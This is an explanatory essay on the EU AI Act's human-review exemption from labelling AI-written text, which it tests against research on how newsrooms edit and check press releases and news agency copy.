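# What lightly edited press releases teach about nominal human review of AI text

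## The labelling rule, its exemption and the comparison with press releases

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its transparency rules in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026. Under Article 50(4), anyone who uses an AI system professionally to write or rewrite text, and publishes the result to inform people about matters of public interest, must disclose that AI wrote or rewrote it. This duty does not apply if a human has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it, meaning ultimate legal responsibility for its publication.

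Newsrooms ran a similar check long before language models existed. Companies, ministries, universities and charities send them finished text that they hope to see published, and news agencies supply finished stories. An editor decides what to publish, and the publisher is responsible for it. Media researchers have compared the text newsrooms receive with the text they publish, which gives us evidence of what human editors do to text that somebody else wrote.

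### The duty and the exemption

The European Commission's *Article 50* gives the provision as it stood in July 2026. The labelling duty covers text "published with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". It has two exceptions. The first covers uses of AI that the law authorises for fighting crime, and matters little to newsrooms. The second, the review exemption, applies where the text has gone through "human review or editorial control" and an individual or a legal person, such as a company, bears editorial responsibility for publishing it.

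As a formula, the condition for going without a label is:

(human review OR editorial control) AND editorial responsibility

Either kind of scrutiny is enough, but the exemption also requires someone to hold editorial responsibility for the publication. A company must label AI-generated articles that nobody there reads before they go online, even if its legal notice names it as the responsible publisher of everything on its news site. An AI-generated article about flood defences also needs a label if a retired hydrologist has carefully checked it but nobody accepts legal responsibility for publishing it. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a page of plain-language answers, gives a shorter version in which reviewed text needs no label. This omits the requirement of editorial responsibility, although the same answer goes on to define the term.

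The exemption applies only to text. Article 50(4) also requires labels on deepfakes, meaning AI-generated images, audio or video that a viewer could take for authentic, regardless of human review. A broadcaster that airs a realistic AI-generated clip of a minister has to disclose that the clip is AI-generated, however carefully its editors examined it. In the Act's preamble (the European Commission's *Recital 134*), the legislators introduce the text duty as a "similar disclosure obligation" and then add the exemption without explaining the difference. They presumably expected a responsible publisher's scrutiny to protect readers roughly as a label would.

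The duty falls on the deployer, the person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority for professional purposes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not legally binding, give the example of a media outlet whose editors use AI to support their written coverage of current events. The outlet is the deployer, not its individual journalists, even if it brings in freelancers to operate the system on its behalf. A hosting service that only passes on what others have generated is not a deployer, nor is someone who receives AI text but had no authority over the system that produced it. On that reasoning, if a company's press office generates a press release with a chatbot and a newspaper prints it, the deployer would probably be the company, not the newspaper. The newspaper would also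 become a deployer if it used its own AI tool to rewrite the release.

The European Commission interprets "matters of public interest" broadly. The category includes politics, public services, the courts and policing, fundamental rights, security, health, the environment, consumer safety, and any economic, financial, scientific or cultural development that may be a subject of public debate. One of the Commission's examples is an AI-generated summary, on a newspaper's website, of an article about a recent town council decision. The summary needs a label unless it qualifies for the exemption, even though a human wrote the article. Another example is a meteorological institute's AI-generated social media message warning citizens about stormy weather and listing precautions to take, so the rule also applies outside the press. The rule does not cover an AI-generated fantasy novel, nor does it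 cover a news summary that a chatbot produces only for the user who asked for it, because nobody has published that summary.

National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Text generated before 2 August 2026 needs no label. Deployers who want more certainty about compliance can sign the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, whose second section covers labels and cases of human review.

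How much of the press the labelling duty applies to depends on what counts as review. In *AI-generated journalism*, Piasecki, Morosoli and colleagues (2024) asked whether everything that media organisations publish is already under editorial control to some extent. If it is, a broad reading of the exemption leaves very little for the duty to cover. They proposed a narrow reading that would exempt AI text only if a journalist had transformed it substantially, beyond paraphrase. The European Commission is less strict. It rules out superficial checks such as correcting the spelling, but allows media companies to rely on their existing editorial processes and standards. The effect of the exemption therefore depends largely on how those processes work in practice, which outsiders can observe, for example, in how media companies handle text from outside suppliers.

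### Press releases, wire copy and churnalism

A press release is text that an organisation writes and sends to newsrooms, hoping they will publish it. It is often structured like a news story, with the main claim at the top and a quotation from someone senior below. Many releases carry an embargo, a time before which newsrooms are not supposed to publish.

Wire copy is finished news text that a news agency supplies to many outlets. The Press Association is the most important agency for domestic news in Britain. It is more than 150 years old, took the name PA Media in 2019 and belongs mostly to a consortium of newspaper publishers, according to the Euromedia Research Group. Reuters, the Associated Press and Agence France-Presse also supply British newsrooms. Supplied copy is text that the outlet did not write, and it consists of press releases, other public relations material and wire copy.

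Press release text usually passes from an organisation to a news agency, then to a newspaper's desk, and then to the reader. *The Quality and Independence of British Journalism*, a Cardiff University study by Lewis, Williams and colleagues, traces one such story. On 24 April 2006 the Public Accounts Committee of the British House of Commons issued a press release about tax credits, a form of state support for families. The tax authority had overpaid some £2.2 billion to about 1.9 million families in 2003–04, and it estimated a similar overpayment for the following year. The Conservative Party and the Child Poverty Action Group, a charity, responded with their own releases. The Press Association merged all three into one story and added two sentences from a statement by the tax authority.

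The next day *The Times*, the *Mirror*, the *Mail* and the *Express* carried articles very close to the agency's, each with small additions. *The Times* added a comment from the Citizens Advice Bureau, and the *Mail* calculated that the money would have paid for 40,000 nurses. Only the *Guardian* took a substantially different angle, concentrating on the unsatisfactory compensation that the government had obtained from the software company responsible. The agency had also made a mistake that anyone comparing its story with the committee's release could have caught. The release gave £15.8 billion as the total paid out in 2004–05, but the agency assigned that figure to 2003–04, and the *Express* repeated the error.

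Some reporters work from both the agency's version and the original release, a route that Lewis and colleagues call triangular. The *Daily Telegraph* seems to have done this in March 2006 with a pension company's announcement that family homes were turning into "ant hills" as people in their thirties moved back in with their parents. Its article included material from the company's releases that the agency had left out. A busy reporter may mistake the agency's story for a second source, though its information came from the same press office.

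Supplied copy gains credibility when it passes through a news agency. Johnston and Forde (2011) interviewed a former online journalist from the Melbourne newspaper *The Age* for *The Silent Partner*, their study of the Australian agency AAP. He indicated that a journalist there could lose their job for turning a press release straight into a story, but that doing the same with AAP copy was accepted practice. He would check a release and follow it up with an interview, and he assumed that AAP had already done so with its own copy. That assumption can be wrong, as it was in 2009, when the makers of a television satire programme invented a research institute, supposedly based in what was actually a boarded-up house, and sent out a bogus survey that named Sydney's residents as the most gullible in Australia. AAP ran the story, and newspaper websites around the country and more than 30 radio stations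 took it up.

Critics call publishing supplied copy with little or no added reporting "churnalism". The word seems to come from Waseem Zakir, a BBC Scotland journalist. In Press Gazette's *Reporters need to ask what they're not being told*, he contrasted reporters who used to go out and find stories with those who now process what arrives: "You get copy coming in on the wires and reporters churn it out". Tony Harcup cited Zakir in a textbook in 2004. According to Johnston and Forde's later article *Churnalism*, the term became popular in 2008 through the Cardiff research and *Flat Earth News*, a polemical book by the journalist Nick Davies. Van Hout and Van Leuven, in *Investigating 'Churnalism' in Real-Time News*, quote Davies's description of journalists as "passive processors of whatever material comes their way".

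The word is a criticism, and the research only partly supports it. *Copy, paste, and publish* (Brück, Knorr and Guenther, 2025) reviewed 46 papers from 1999 to 2024 and found mixed results on how common the practice is, and benefits for journalists as well as risks. Copying a text also doesn't mean failing to check it. A newspaper that prints an official storm warning word for word may be giving readers what they need, provided someone has checked that the warning is genuine and current. An unchanged text is therefore a reason to suspect a light review, but it does not prove one.

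### Nominal and substantive review

In an invented case, a language model drafts 300 words about a council meeting. According to the draft, the council voted 14 to 11 to close a swimming pool in March, which will save €400,000 a year. The editor on duty reads the draft once, corrects the spelling of a street name and approves it, all in about a minute. This is a nominal review, in which a human approves the text without checking whether its claims are true.

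If a colleague who covers the council receives the same draft, she checks each claim against the minutes. She finds that the vote and the date are right, but that the €400,000 is the saving over four years. She corrects the sentence, and she has the authority to drop the story if the minutes don't support it. This might take her twenty minutes. Her review is substantive because a competent human checks the claims against sources and can change or reject the text.

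In both versions, a human approved the article and the same company is responsible for it. If the draft's figure had been correct, the two editors would have published almost identical text, and readers could not have told from it which review had taken place.

The exemption assumes that a responsible publisher's review is real scrutiny. Publishers do have reasons to review carefully, since they bear the legal responsibility and have reputations to lose. But newspapers had the same reasons when they handled press releases and wire copy, and researchers can often compare those originals with the published versions. How often was the newspapers' review substantive, and is there good reason to expect anything different when a language model has written the draft?

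## How newsroom studies trace copied text, and what they found

Researchers can rarely watch an editor decide whether to check a press release, so most studies of supplied copy measure copying, which gives only indirect evidence about checking.

The Cardiff University study, the source of the tax credits story above, is still the usual starting point. The university published it in full on 1 February 2008. Press Gazette, which was serialising *Flat Earth News* that week, announced the release in *‘Churnalism’ or journalism* (Stabe, 2008) and presented the research as support for the book.

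### Tracing British news by hand

Lewis and colleagues collected domestic news from five national newspapers over two weeks in 2006, one in late March and one in late April. Four were "quality" papers (the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, *The Times* and the *Daily Telegraph*) and the fifth was the mid-market *Daily Mail*. Of the 2,207 newspaper items, 71% were ordinary articles and about a quarter were news in brief. The researchers also collected 402 broadcast items, mostly from the BBC, including its evening television news and the radio programmes *Today* and *The World at One*. They picked these outlets because they expected to find the least copying there.

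For every item, the researchers searched for press releases, agency stories and earlier reports in other media on the same subject. They then judged whether all, most, part, very little or none of the item came from that material. The work was slow because newspapers rarely named such sources and the researchers might have to follow several leads for a single story.

The scale mixes copied wording with copied information. In *A Compromised Fourth Estate?*, Lewis, Williams and Franklin (2008) describe the stories that came entirely from agencies or other media as almost verbatim copies. But for one of their examples of verbatim copying, a *Daily Mail* story about the health risks of oily fish, someone at the *Mail* had combined facts and quotations from two Press Association stories and a third from a regional agency.

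Readers would have had little idea where the text came from. A named journalist had the byline on 72% of the newspaper items, and only 1% credited the Press Association or another agency. Yet 30% of the items came entirely from agencies or other media, and another 19% mainly from them. The Press Association was by far the largest supplier, and at least some of its copy appeared in 47% of newspaper items. One front-page story in the *Telegraph*, about broken sewer pipes at the Wembley stadium site, appeared under a staff reporter's name. Most of its key facts and quotations were in the previous day's agency copy, and the rest had already appeared in the *Sun* and the *Evening Standard*.

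A newspaper and an agency can also share wording because both used the same source. Lewis and colleagues thought this was unlikely to explain most of the matches, since journalists usually look at the agency's version of a story they are writing, often before anything else. That seems reasonable, but it relies on journalists' general habits, and the researchers could not confirm it for each story.

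Ten percent of newspaper items came entirely from press releases and other public relations (PR) material, and another 9% came mostly from it. A *Times* article about a soldier's George Cross, a British medal for bravery, repeated a Ministry of Defence release almost word for word. The *Mail* did much the same with a drug company's release about a hay fever vaccine. PR material was most common in health stories, 37% of which came entirely or mostly from it. Of the PR material in the newspapers, 38% came from businesses and 11% from charities and other non-governmental organisations.

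The researchers then combined the two kinds of source:

| Share of the item that came from PR, agencies or other media | Newspapers | Broadcast |
|---|---|---|
| All | 38% | 21% |
| Most | 22% | 13% |
| Part, mixed with other information | 13% | 25% |
| Little | 7% | 20% |
| None found | 12% | 18% |
| Unclear | 8% | 3% |

Of the newspaper items, 60% came wholly or mainly from this material, and 12% appeared to contain none of it. The figures for agencies (49%) and PR (19%) add up to more than 60% because the same story can count under both headings. The 60% somewhat overstates the share of supplied copy because it also includes stories taken from rival newspapers, which had not supplied them.

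The stories that drew on both PR material and agency copy matter most for the question of review. Lewis and colleagues identified 259 stories that seemed to come entirely from PR material, and found that 47% of them, about 120 stories in two weeks, closely matched agency copy. These stories probably took the same route as the tax credits story, from press release through agency to newspaper. If the newspaper trusted the agency to have checked them, as the former journalist from *The Age* did, a light check at the agency was followed by another light check at the newspaper.

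Just over half of the *Guardian*'s stories came wholly or mainly from supplied material or other media, compared with around two-thirds at *The Times* and the *Telegraph*. Even the *Guardian*'s rate is high for a newspaper with its reputation and specialist staff.

Broadcasters relied less than newspapers on such material. Only 34% of their items came wholly or mainly from it, and they more often used it as a prompt for their own reporting. Most of the gap was in agency copy, since 17% of broadcast items came wholly or mainly from PR, against 19% in newspapers. Format seems to explain part of the difference. Short items read by a studio presenter relied most on PR, while reporters' longer pieces were much more likely to contain something new. A 15-second BBC item about the rapper Snoop Dogg's arrest at Heathrow drew almost entirely on the *Sun* and the Press Association.

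The extra airtime allowed *Today* to examine a press release that newspapers reproduced fairly uncritically. The finance company Easymoney had commissioned research which claimed that young people were becoming more impatient, to get coverage for its online mortgages. *Today* used the release to introduce the subject, then had Stelios Haji-Ioannou, the owner of the "Easy" brand, debate it on air with the psychologist Oliver James. Listeners therefore heard the company's claim alongside a competent critic, who objected to both the findings and the use of hastily constructed research for publicity.

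### The 80% figure and the limits of the study

People often cite the Cardiff study for the claim that 80% of British news is recycled. That figure is the sum of the first four rows of the newspaper column (38 + 22 + 13 + 7), so it counts every item that contained any traceable material from PR, agencies or other media.

Some of the stories in the 80% involved a good deal of journalism. In March 2006 the *Mail* ran a front-page article on new guidelines for salt in food. It took the basic facts from the Press Association but added contrary research and the views of health campaigners, which turned a routine announcement into an attack on the regulator. A *Guardian* report two days later on job cuts in the National Health Service would presumably also count towards the 80%. A small part of that story had already appeared on agency wires and the BBC website, but the rest came from interviews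 with many hospital trusts.

The figure also changes as people repeat it. Johnston and Forde put the share of stories with PR and agency copy at 88%, which matches the Cardiff data only if the 8% of unclear cases count as copied. The study itself also contains a different 80%, from the PR practitioner Julia Hobsbawm, who estimates that 60%, "and more commonly 80 per cent", of the output of any broadcaster or broadsheet has a PR element. That was her impression, and the researchers did not measure it. The study's measured 60% is a better guide to how much editors leave unchanged, and the 38% of items that came entirely from elsewhere is better still.

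The Cardiff figures are probably too low in one respect, because Lewis and colleagues counted PR only where they could find it, and skilled publicists leave few traces. Mark Borkowski, who handled publicity for the television presenter Noel Edmonds, told them that he placed interviews with a few chosen outlets and sent sound bites to particular journalists, because mass mailings of press releases no longer worked well. A further 13% of newspaper items looked like PR, but the researchers could not find a release for them. One was a report in the *Independent* that *Rainbow* had topped a survey of favourite children's programmes. A BBC magazine had commissioned the survey, and someone very probably promoted it.

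Other limits make it uncertain how widely the results apply. The sample covers only national outlets with relatively large staffs, in one country, over two weeks, so a few large stories could have shifted the percentages. Earlier work by Franklin, one of the Cardiff researchers, suggests that poorly resourced weekly papers accept more PR than well-resourced dailies, so the local press may copy more. The data are also twenty years old, from when print was still the main product of all five newspapers. These limits don't make the finding implausible, but they are reasons not to apply a precise figure such as 60% to other newsrooms.

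### Following press releases through an Australian agency

Lewis and colleagues mostly worked backwards from published stories, but researchers can also start from the press release. In *The news triumvirate*, Forde and Johnston (2013) tried out a three-stage method that followed releases and other PR material into Australian Associated Press (AAP) copy, and from there to the websites of metropolitan newspapers. Earlier researchers had usually tracked either press releases or agency copy, but not both, which makes it easy to mistake an agency story for independent reporting. Forde and Johnston concluded that the agency can become the "de facto distributor" of PR material.

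Tracing text forwards from a press release to news stories is hard because an agency reporter may combine whole paragraphs from the release with quotations from a press conference. A researcher who has only the release will recognise only part of the story, but one who also has the press conference transcript may find that the organisation supplied all of it.

Johnston and Forde had earlier sorted 741 stories by source in the online "Breaking News" sections of *The Age* and Sydney's *Daily Telegraph*. At *The Age*, 96% came from AAP or Agence France-Presse without any staff input. The *Telegraph*'s share was between 80% and 90%, a less certain figure because the site also recycled stories from its sister papers. These rates are far above Cardiff's, but the sections existed largely to publish incoming agency copy, so the rates are weak evidence about the rest of either newspaper.

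Another Australian figure needs more caution. In 2010 the news website Crikey and the Australian Centre for Independent Journalism had students examine more than 2,200 stories from five days of ten newspapers. According to J-Source's *PR provides half the news published in Australian newspapers*, about 55% of the stories depended on PR, with the *Sydney Morning Herald* lowest at 42%. A story counted as dependent if it came from a press release or other promotional material, even if the journalist had done further work on it. It also counted if it presented a single, very positive angle without verification or another source, whether or not the students had found a release. A reader's comment in *More than half Australian newspaper content is PR-led, says six-month study* pointed out that the researchers seemed to have established only how often a release was the original source of a story.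 The objection is fair, because a story can start from a release without copying much of its text.

In 1993, according to Johnston and Forde, a government reform commission in Australia found that 279 government media releases had led to 220 news stories that were "reproduced virtually unchanged". All the releases came from government, however, and a small newspaper may have little to add to an official announcement.

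### How software measures copying

Tracing stories by hand limits a study to a few thousand items. Software can compare hundreds of thousands if researchers define copying in a way a program can count. The main measures differ in how they treat word order, small changes and length.

One approach looks for shared word sequences. In *Detecting Textual Reuse in News Stories, At Scale*, Nicholls (2019) used sequences of five and seven consecutive words (5-grams and 7-grams). His program recorded every such sequence in each article and looked it up in an index of agency stories, press releases and other articles. Shorter sequences catch more copying but also more coincidences, while longer ones are more reliable but miss text in which an editor has changed a few words. Nicholls preferred seven words. Because stock phrases such as "in the early hours of the morning" can still match by coincidence,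 he recommended ignoring any sequence that appears 50 times or more, as well as articles in which no more than 5% of the sequences overlap.

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. A program can count these in characters or in words. Two identical texts have an edit distance of zero.

A third measure, ROUGE-L recall, comes from research on automatic summaries. It uses the longest common subsequence, the longest list of words that appear in both texts in the same order, whether or not other words stand between them:

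ROUGE-L recall = length of the longest common subsequence / number of words in the source

Suppose that the draft about the swimming pool from the earlier example contains this 12-word sentence:

*The council will close the pool in March to save €400,000 yearly.*

An editor changes it to:

*The council will shut the pool in March to save €400,000 annually.*

The editor has replaced "close" with "shut" and "yearly" with "annually". The longest common subsequence is 10 words long: "the council will the pool in March to save €400,000". ROUGE-L recall is therefore 10/12, or 83%. The word-level edit distance is 2.

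Counting shared sequences gives a much lower result. A 12-word sentence contains eight five-word sequences, one starting at each of the first eight words. Only three of the eight (38%) remain, because the other five include "close" or "yearly". With seven-word sequences, one of six remains (17%). Depending on the measure, the same two synonyms leave from 17% to 83% of the sentence in place.

Length causes another problem, because ROUGE-L recall measures how much of the release survives in the article, rather than how much of the article came from the release. If a newspaper prints the first 100 words of a 500-word release and adds nothing, recall is 20%, although every published word is copied. If it prints the whole release and adds 1,000 words of its own reporting, recall is 100%.

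Boumans, Trilling and colleagues (2018), in *The Agency Makes the (Online) News World Go Round*, developed a "churnalism index" partly to solve this. They argued that a journalist who only shortens a text has contributed no information, so they subtracted the difference in length from the edit distance before dividing by the length of the article:

churnalism index = 1 − (edit distance − (source length − article length)) / article length

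A score of 1 means that the article consists entirely of source text, possibly cut. Four different edits of the pool sentence show how far the measures can disagree, with all lengths and edits counted in words:

| What the editor did | Published sentence | Five-word sequences kept | ROUGE-L recall | Churnalism index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced two words with synonyms | The council will shut the pool in March to save €400,000 annually. | 3 of 8 | 83% | 0.83 |
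| Cut the ending | The council will close the pool in March. | 4 of 8 | 67% | 1.00 |
| Moved the ending to the front | To save €400,000 yearly, the council will close the pool in March. | 4 of 8 | 67% | 0.33 |
| Corrected the figure | The council will close the pool in March to save €100,000 yearly. | 6 of 8 | 92% | 0.92 |

Before calculating their index, Boumans and colleagues had to match articles to the agency stories they came from. They used cosine similarity, which compares the words in two texts regardless of their order, so moving the end of a sentence to the front doesn't change the score. The score runs from 0, for texts with no words in common, to 1, for texts with the same words. After inspecting examples by hand, they set the threshold for a link at 0.65, where most of the content is identical. An article that took only two paragraphs from the agency would usually score lower.

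### Results from the automated studies

Boumans and colleagues applied these measures to Dutch news from 2014. They compared all 119,452 stories that the national agency ANP released that year with 247,161 articles from three newspapers, their websites and the online-only outlet Nu.nl. They left out opinion, lifestyle, show business and regional sections.

In print, an average of 23% of articles came largely from the agency. The share was 12% at the popular *De Telegraaf*, 16% at the quality paper *de Volkskrant* and 48% at the free paper *Metro*. The two paid newspapers were well below the 49% of British newspaper items that Lewis and colleagues traced wholly or mainly to agencies and other media. Online, the average was 68%, and at Nu.nl it was 75%.

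The websites also changed the text less than the print newspapers did. Their agency-based articles had an average churnalism index of 0.87, which typically means that someone shortened the agency's story and rephrased at most one or two words. The print average was 0.74. In an example with that score, the newspaper had altered the headline and the first sentence but added no information. Nu.nl took most of its news from the agency and rewrote it more than the other sites did, with a score of 0.72, but it didn't do much more reporting than they did.

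Dutch journalists evidently used press releases but almost never printed them unchanged. Boumans and colleagues cite a related study of articles about organisations, in which only three of 19,985 Dutch newspaper articles and one of 6,147 agency articles were replicas of those organisations' press releases. Nicholls notes that the same research found that a release had prompted roughly one newspaper article in ten.

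Nicholls collected more than 162,000 articles that leading news sites in Britain and the United States published between 13 April and 12 May 2017. He compared them with about 125,000 stories from four news agencies (the Associated Press, Agence France-Presse, the Press Association and Reuters) and about 24,600 releases from PR Newswire, a commercial distributor. He classified 70.1% of the content as original, 27.3% as agency copy, 1.4% as quotations, 1.1% as unexplained overlap between news outlets, and 0.05% as PR Newswire releases.

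The 27.3% is a share of text, whereas the Cardiff percentages are shares of stories, so the difference between them does not measure a decline. Nicholls also used software to find identical wording, while Lewis and colleagues had people judge where the information came from. His method could therefore count a reworded agency story as original even if theirs classed it as mainly agency copy. Still, he considered his result for agency copy robust, and it points to less copying than earlier researchers had reported.

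Nicholls found that websites generally credited agency copy when they used a lot of it. Of the articles that did not credit an agency, three-quarters contained 1% agency text or less. In the Netherlands, Nu.nl credited ANP in 96% of its agency-based articles, but *De Telegraaf* never did so in print or online. The undisclosed copying that Lewis and colleagues found in 2006 therefore seems to be a habit of particular publishers and formats rather than an automatic result of using an agency.

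The 0.05% figure for press releases is less informative than it looks, because PR Newswire carries only part of what press offices send out, and many PR agencies now email text directly to individual journalists, where researchers can't collect it. Nicholls himself advised caution on this point. About 33,000 seven-word sequences from PR Newswire turned up in the news articles, and some 14,000 of these were also in agency copy, so a good part of the text may have reached the news sites through an agency. This fits the Cardiff account of how releases travel.

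A study of American companies also found less copying than critics would expect. Golitsynskiy (2013), in *Computational Methods Applied to Mass Communication Research*, compared 6,171 press releases with 48,664 related news articles. He found 1,643 pairs, involving at most 3.4% of the articles, that shared a word-for-word passage long enough to suggest the journalist had used the release. He concluded that the problem might be less severe than earlier researchers had claimed, but that journalists might also be paraphrasing releases, which his method could not detect. A simple comparison of releases and articles would have missed his most striking case, in which a corporation wrote statements and persuaded elected officials to repeat them, and the media then reported them as ordinary news.

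Copying is more common in some other countries, at least by broader measures. Nicholls cites a French study in which 39% of the text in the average news story was not original, and a Greek one in which 56% of articles had at least 40% non-original content. Both studies count text from any earlier source, including competitors, as non-original.

Evidence on change over time is mixed. *A gatekeeper among gatekeepers* compared Dutch political news in 1996, 2008 and 2013 and found that the influence of ANP, the national news agency, on print newspapers had increased only slightly, while online newspapers depended on it heavily. In Switzerland, Vogler and Schäfer's *Growing Influence of University PR on Science News Coverage?* combined automated comparisons with manual analysis and found that a growing amount of newspaper coverage drew on universities' media releases between 2003 and 2017. Šķestere's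 *Pulling a rabbit out of a hat* (2025) studied the question in Latvia, which like the Netherlands has a single national agency, by examining online coverage of a major reform of local government.

Together, the studies show that newspapers, and especially their websites, have published large amounts of agency text with little change. They do not support the broader claim that most news is copied. Researchers found many examples of press releases copied word for word in British newspapers from 2006, but such copying was rare in Dutch newspapers from 2014. Paid print newspapers copied less than free ones, and broadcasters copied less than newspapers. Some of this variation must come from real differences between newsrooms, but it is hard to tell how much because the studies used such different methods.

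### What overlap reveals about checking

One version in the table of edited sentences involved a real check. In the invented case, €400,000 was the saving over four years, so the correct annual figure was €100,000. The editor who looked this up changed only that figure and kept 92% of the source sentence. Another editor replaced two words with synonyms, keeping 83% of the sentence and leaving the error in place. Someone ranking the two edits by text overlap would wrongly conclude that the second editor had reviewed the draft more thoroughly.

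Real newsrooms produce the same pattern. Lewis and colleagues found that a March 2006 *Guardian* report on a woman's trial for the murder of her elderly husband differed in places from the wording of the previous day's agency copy, but all the facts and quotations were the same. Nicholls read a sample of overlapping articles himself and found extensive rewriting in stories that one outlet had taken from another. Sometimes he could not tell whether a journalist had worked from a particular competitor's article. However, the sources and quotations were generally identical, and he saw no meaningful new reporting.

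Rewriting can even introduce errors. In 2010 FebFast, an Australian charity that campaigns on the dangers of alcohol and drugs, sent out survey results under the headline "No sex, please—We're drinkers!" The press release said many Australians would rather give up sex, their car, technology and their friends than go without alcohol for a month. Johnston and Forde compared this with AAP's version, which dropped the "many" and attributed the preference to Australians in general. Yet the agency's own story included the survey figures, which showed that only one in five drinkers would rather have given up sex, 12% their car and 12% their friends. News sites in Australia, India and Britain ran similar headlines, and the British *Daily Star* changed the wording again, added a sentence from an Australian living in London and credited its own reporter. By the usual measures of overlap, both AAP and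 the *Star* had done more editing than a website that pasted in the charity's release, but the pasted release would have informed readers better.

A careful check can also leave a text unchanged. If the *Times* reporter had looked up the official citation for the George Cross and found everything in the release correct, the published article would be the same. Boumans and colleagues stress that news agencies are high-quality sources and that there is nothing inherently wrong with using their text.

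Overlap is therefore most useful for deciding where to look. If a newsroom publishes thousands of supplied texts and almost never changes a fact in them, either its suppliers are very accurate or its editors are missing errors. Comparing texts reveals more when researchers know that a supplied text contained an error, because if the sentence with the error is unchanged, the error was published. The same would apply to comparing AI drafts with the articles newsrooms make from them.

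## What editors correct in supplied copy, and what they let through

An editor can change a press release's form (such as its length, headline, tone and promotional wording) and its substance (the facts and conclusions that readers take from it). Researchers who compare releases with published articles find changes of form almost everywhere, but less evidence that anyone checked the substance.

### Rewording, toning down and attributing

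Journalists who rework corporate press releases edit mainly for readability and neutrality. For readability, they shorten and simplify sentences, choose everyday words, replace figures and symbols with words, and add brief background. For neutrality, they remove company and product names, tone down or delete praise, and attribute to the company any statements they don't want to be responsible for. They edit town council press releases in much the same way, but they also strengthen the negative points and tell the news from the citizen's point of view.

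Suppose that an invented company sends out this sentence:

*HydroNova is proud to unveil the revolutionary FilterPro 3, which eliminates 99% of microplastics from tap water.*

A newspaper prints:

*A new filter removes almost all microplastics from tap water, according to its manufacturer.*

The editor has cut the boast and both names, replaced a figure with words and attributed the claim to the manufacturer. These changes improve the sentence, but they take about a minute and can be made without checking whether the filter works. Readers can see from "according to its manufacturer" that the claim comes from an interested party, but the phrase also keeps the sentence accurate even if the filter removes nothing.

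Lewis and colleagues compared the Press Association's story on the "ant hills" announcement of March 2006 with the pension company's two releases and found that the reporter had reworded, selected and reordered the material. All the quotations and all but one of the facts came from the releases. The exception was an estimate that 3.5 million people in their thirties had moved back in with their parents, which the reporter presumably took from the company's research report.

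The agency was more careful than the company in introducing the finding as something that research "claimed". But it also turned a forecast into a description of the present. One release contained the prediction that parents and children "will increasingly be moving back in with each other", while in the agency's story young people "are increasingly returning to the family home". The trend was also described as under way elsewhere in the releases, however.

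Editors can also make a text less neutral. In the tax credits story, the *Mirror* changed the agency's "report" to a "shock report". The *Mail* turned a rather dry government release about guidelines for school nurses into a front-page article headlined "A birth-control nurse for all schools". Both papers clearly edited the material, but the more dramatic tone doesn't show that they checked it.

Reporters sometimes have to do more than adjust the wording. Maat, Van Hout and De Preter (2011), in *Writing from news sources*, analysed how a reporter wrote a Belgian news article about the launch of Apple TV. The ready-made source texts supplied an angle that let the reporter write quickly, but the reporter still had to bring in other angles to balance the story, give it authority and make it more newsworthy. This is a single case, but it suggests that even a story written largely from supplied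 text can involve some independent judgement.

### What journalists add to a release

In *Reconsidering churnalism*, Schafraad measured how often journalists do more than reword press releases. The study started from all roughly 820 releases that 30 large Dutch companies issued in 2012. The sampled outlets, which included three newspapers, two large news websites and the news agency ANP, published 784 articles about 220 of them.

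Rejection was the most common decision, since nearly three-quarters of the releases led to no article. But rejection does not filter out every weak story. Lewis and colleagues judged that 12% of the British newspaper stories they studied had appeared only because of public relations activity. One, in the *Independent*, was about women who found housework "therapeutic and empowering", and drew mostly on a television channel's publicity for its online survey. The researchers acknowledged that news value is subjective, but the decision to run this story is hard to defend.

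Schafraad uses "journalistic capital" to mean the time, expertise, skills and contacts that a reporter can bring to a story. An article scored 0 if it copied, edited or rewrote the release without new content. It scored 1 if the journalist had added information, quotations or commentary, or had made the release part of a broader story. 84% of the articles scored 1, far more than the word "churnalism" would suggest, but the measure is lenient because an article with one added sentence of background gets the same score as one based on a week's investigation.

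The study also recorded whether each article used zero, one, or more than one additional source. The mean was 0.81 and the standard deviation 0.87. If these categories were scored 0, 1 and 2, about half of the articles had no additional source, a fifth had one and three in ten had more than one. In that case, at least a third of all the articles must have contained new material without citing a new source. Such material may be useful background, but it is unlikely to include an outsider's view of whether the company's claims are true.

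Journalists put more of this effort into some releases than others. Schafraad rated each release from 0 to 4 on several features that make events newsworthy. Each extra point for controversy, meaning openly opposed positions in the text, raised the odds that a journalist would add something by about 80%. Journalists also tended to add more sources to more controversial releases. Surprise lowered the odds of an addition by about 40%, and good news and prominent people each lowered them by about 30%. Releases that mentioned powerful people or institutions attracted fewer additional sources, possibly because journalists considered them reliable.

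The odds of added content were also about 60% lower online than offline, and they rose by about half with each day between the release and the article. These features explain only around a fifth of the variation, and the study covers large companies in one country. Still, the pattern is poorly suited to catching errors, because journalists added the least reporting to surprising claims with good consequences and no visible opponent, and those traits don't make a claim more likely to be true.

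### Checks that readers can see

Lewis and colleagues looked for visible signs of checking in their British sample. They found that 87% of the items relied on one main source, and examined whether the journalist had added context from other substantive information or views. They also looked for corroboration in 112 newspaper articles built on specific factual claims.

| What the researchers looked for | Thorough | Brief | None |
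|---|---|---|---|
| Context for the main source, newspapers | 19% | 31% | 50% |
| Context for the main source, broadcast | 42% | 30% | 28% |
| Corroboration of factual claims, 112 newspaper articles | 12% | 18% | 70% |

Only about 13 of the 112 articles corroborated their claims thoroughly. One was a *Telegraph* report on burying nuclear waste. Other newspapers relied mostly on a release from the government's advisory committee and a more critical one from Friends of the Earth, but the *Telegraph* added information and opinion from two academic sources. A *Mail* article about angina in middle-aged women only just counted as briefly corroborated, with a very short qualifying statement from the British Heart Foundation at the end. Another *Mail* article that day, in which a liver expert compared Britain's drinking to Hogarth's *Gin Lane*, included no one else's view.

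The 112 articles are just over 5% of the newspaper sample. Many of the other articles surely contained figures that somebody could have checked, so the definition of a story built on factual claims must have been narrow. The 70% therefore describes a small and unusual group of stories and is not a rate for British news in general.

The researchers could also record only what appeared in print or on air, so they counted an article as uncorroborated even if the reporter had confirmed every figure without mentioning it. Such checks may be common. Of 42 journalists Lewis and colleagues consulted, 34 thought journalists checked the content of PR material always or more often than not, while seven thought this happened rarely. Over half said the number of checks on their own stories varied too much to answer, but those who could give a number reported more than three on average.

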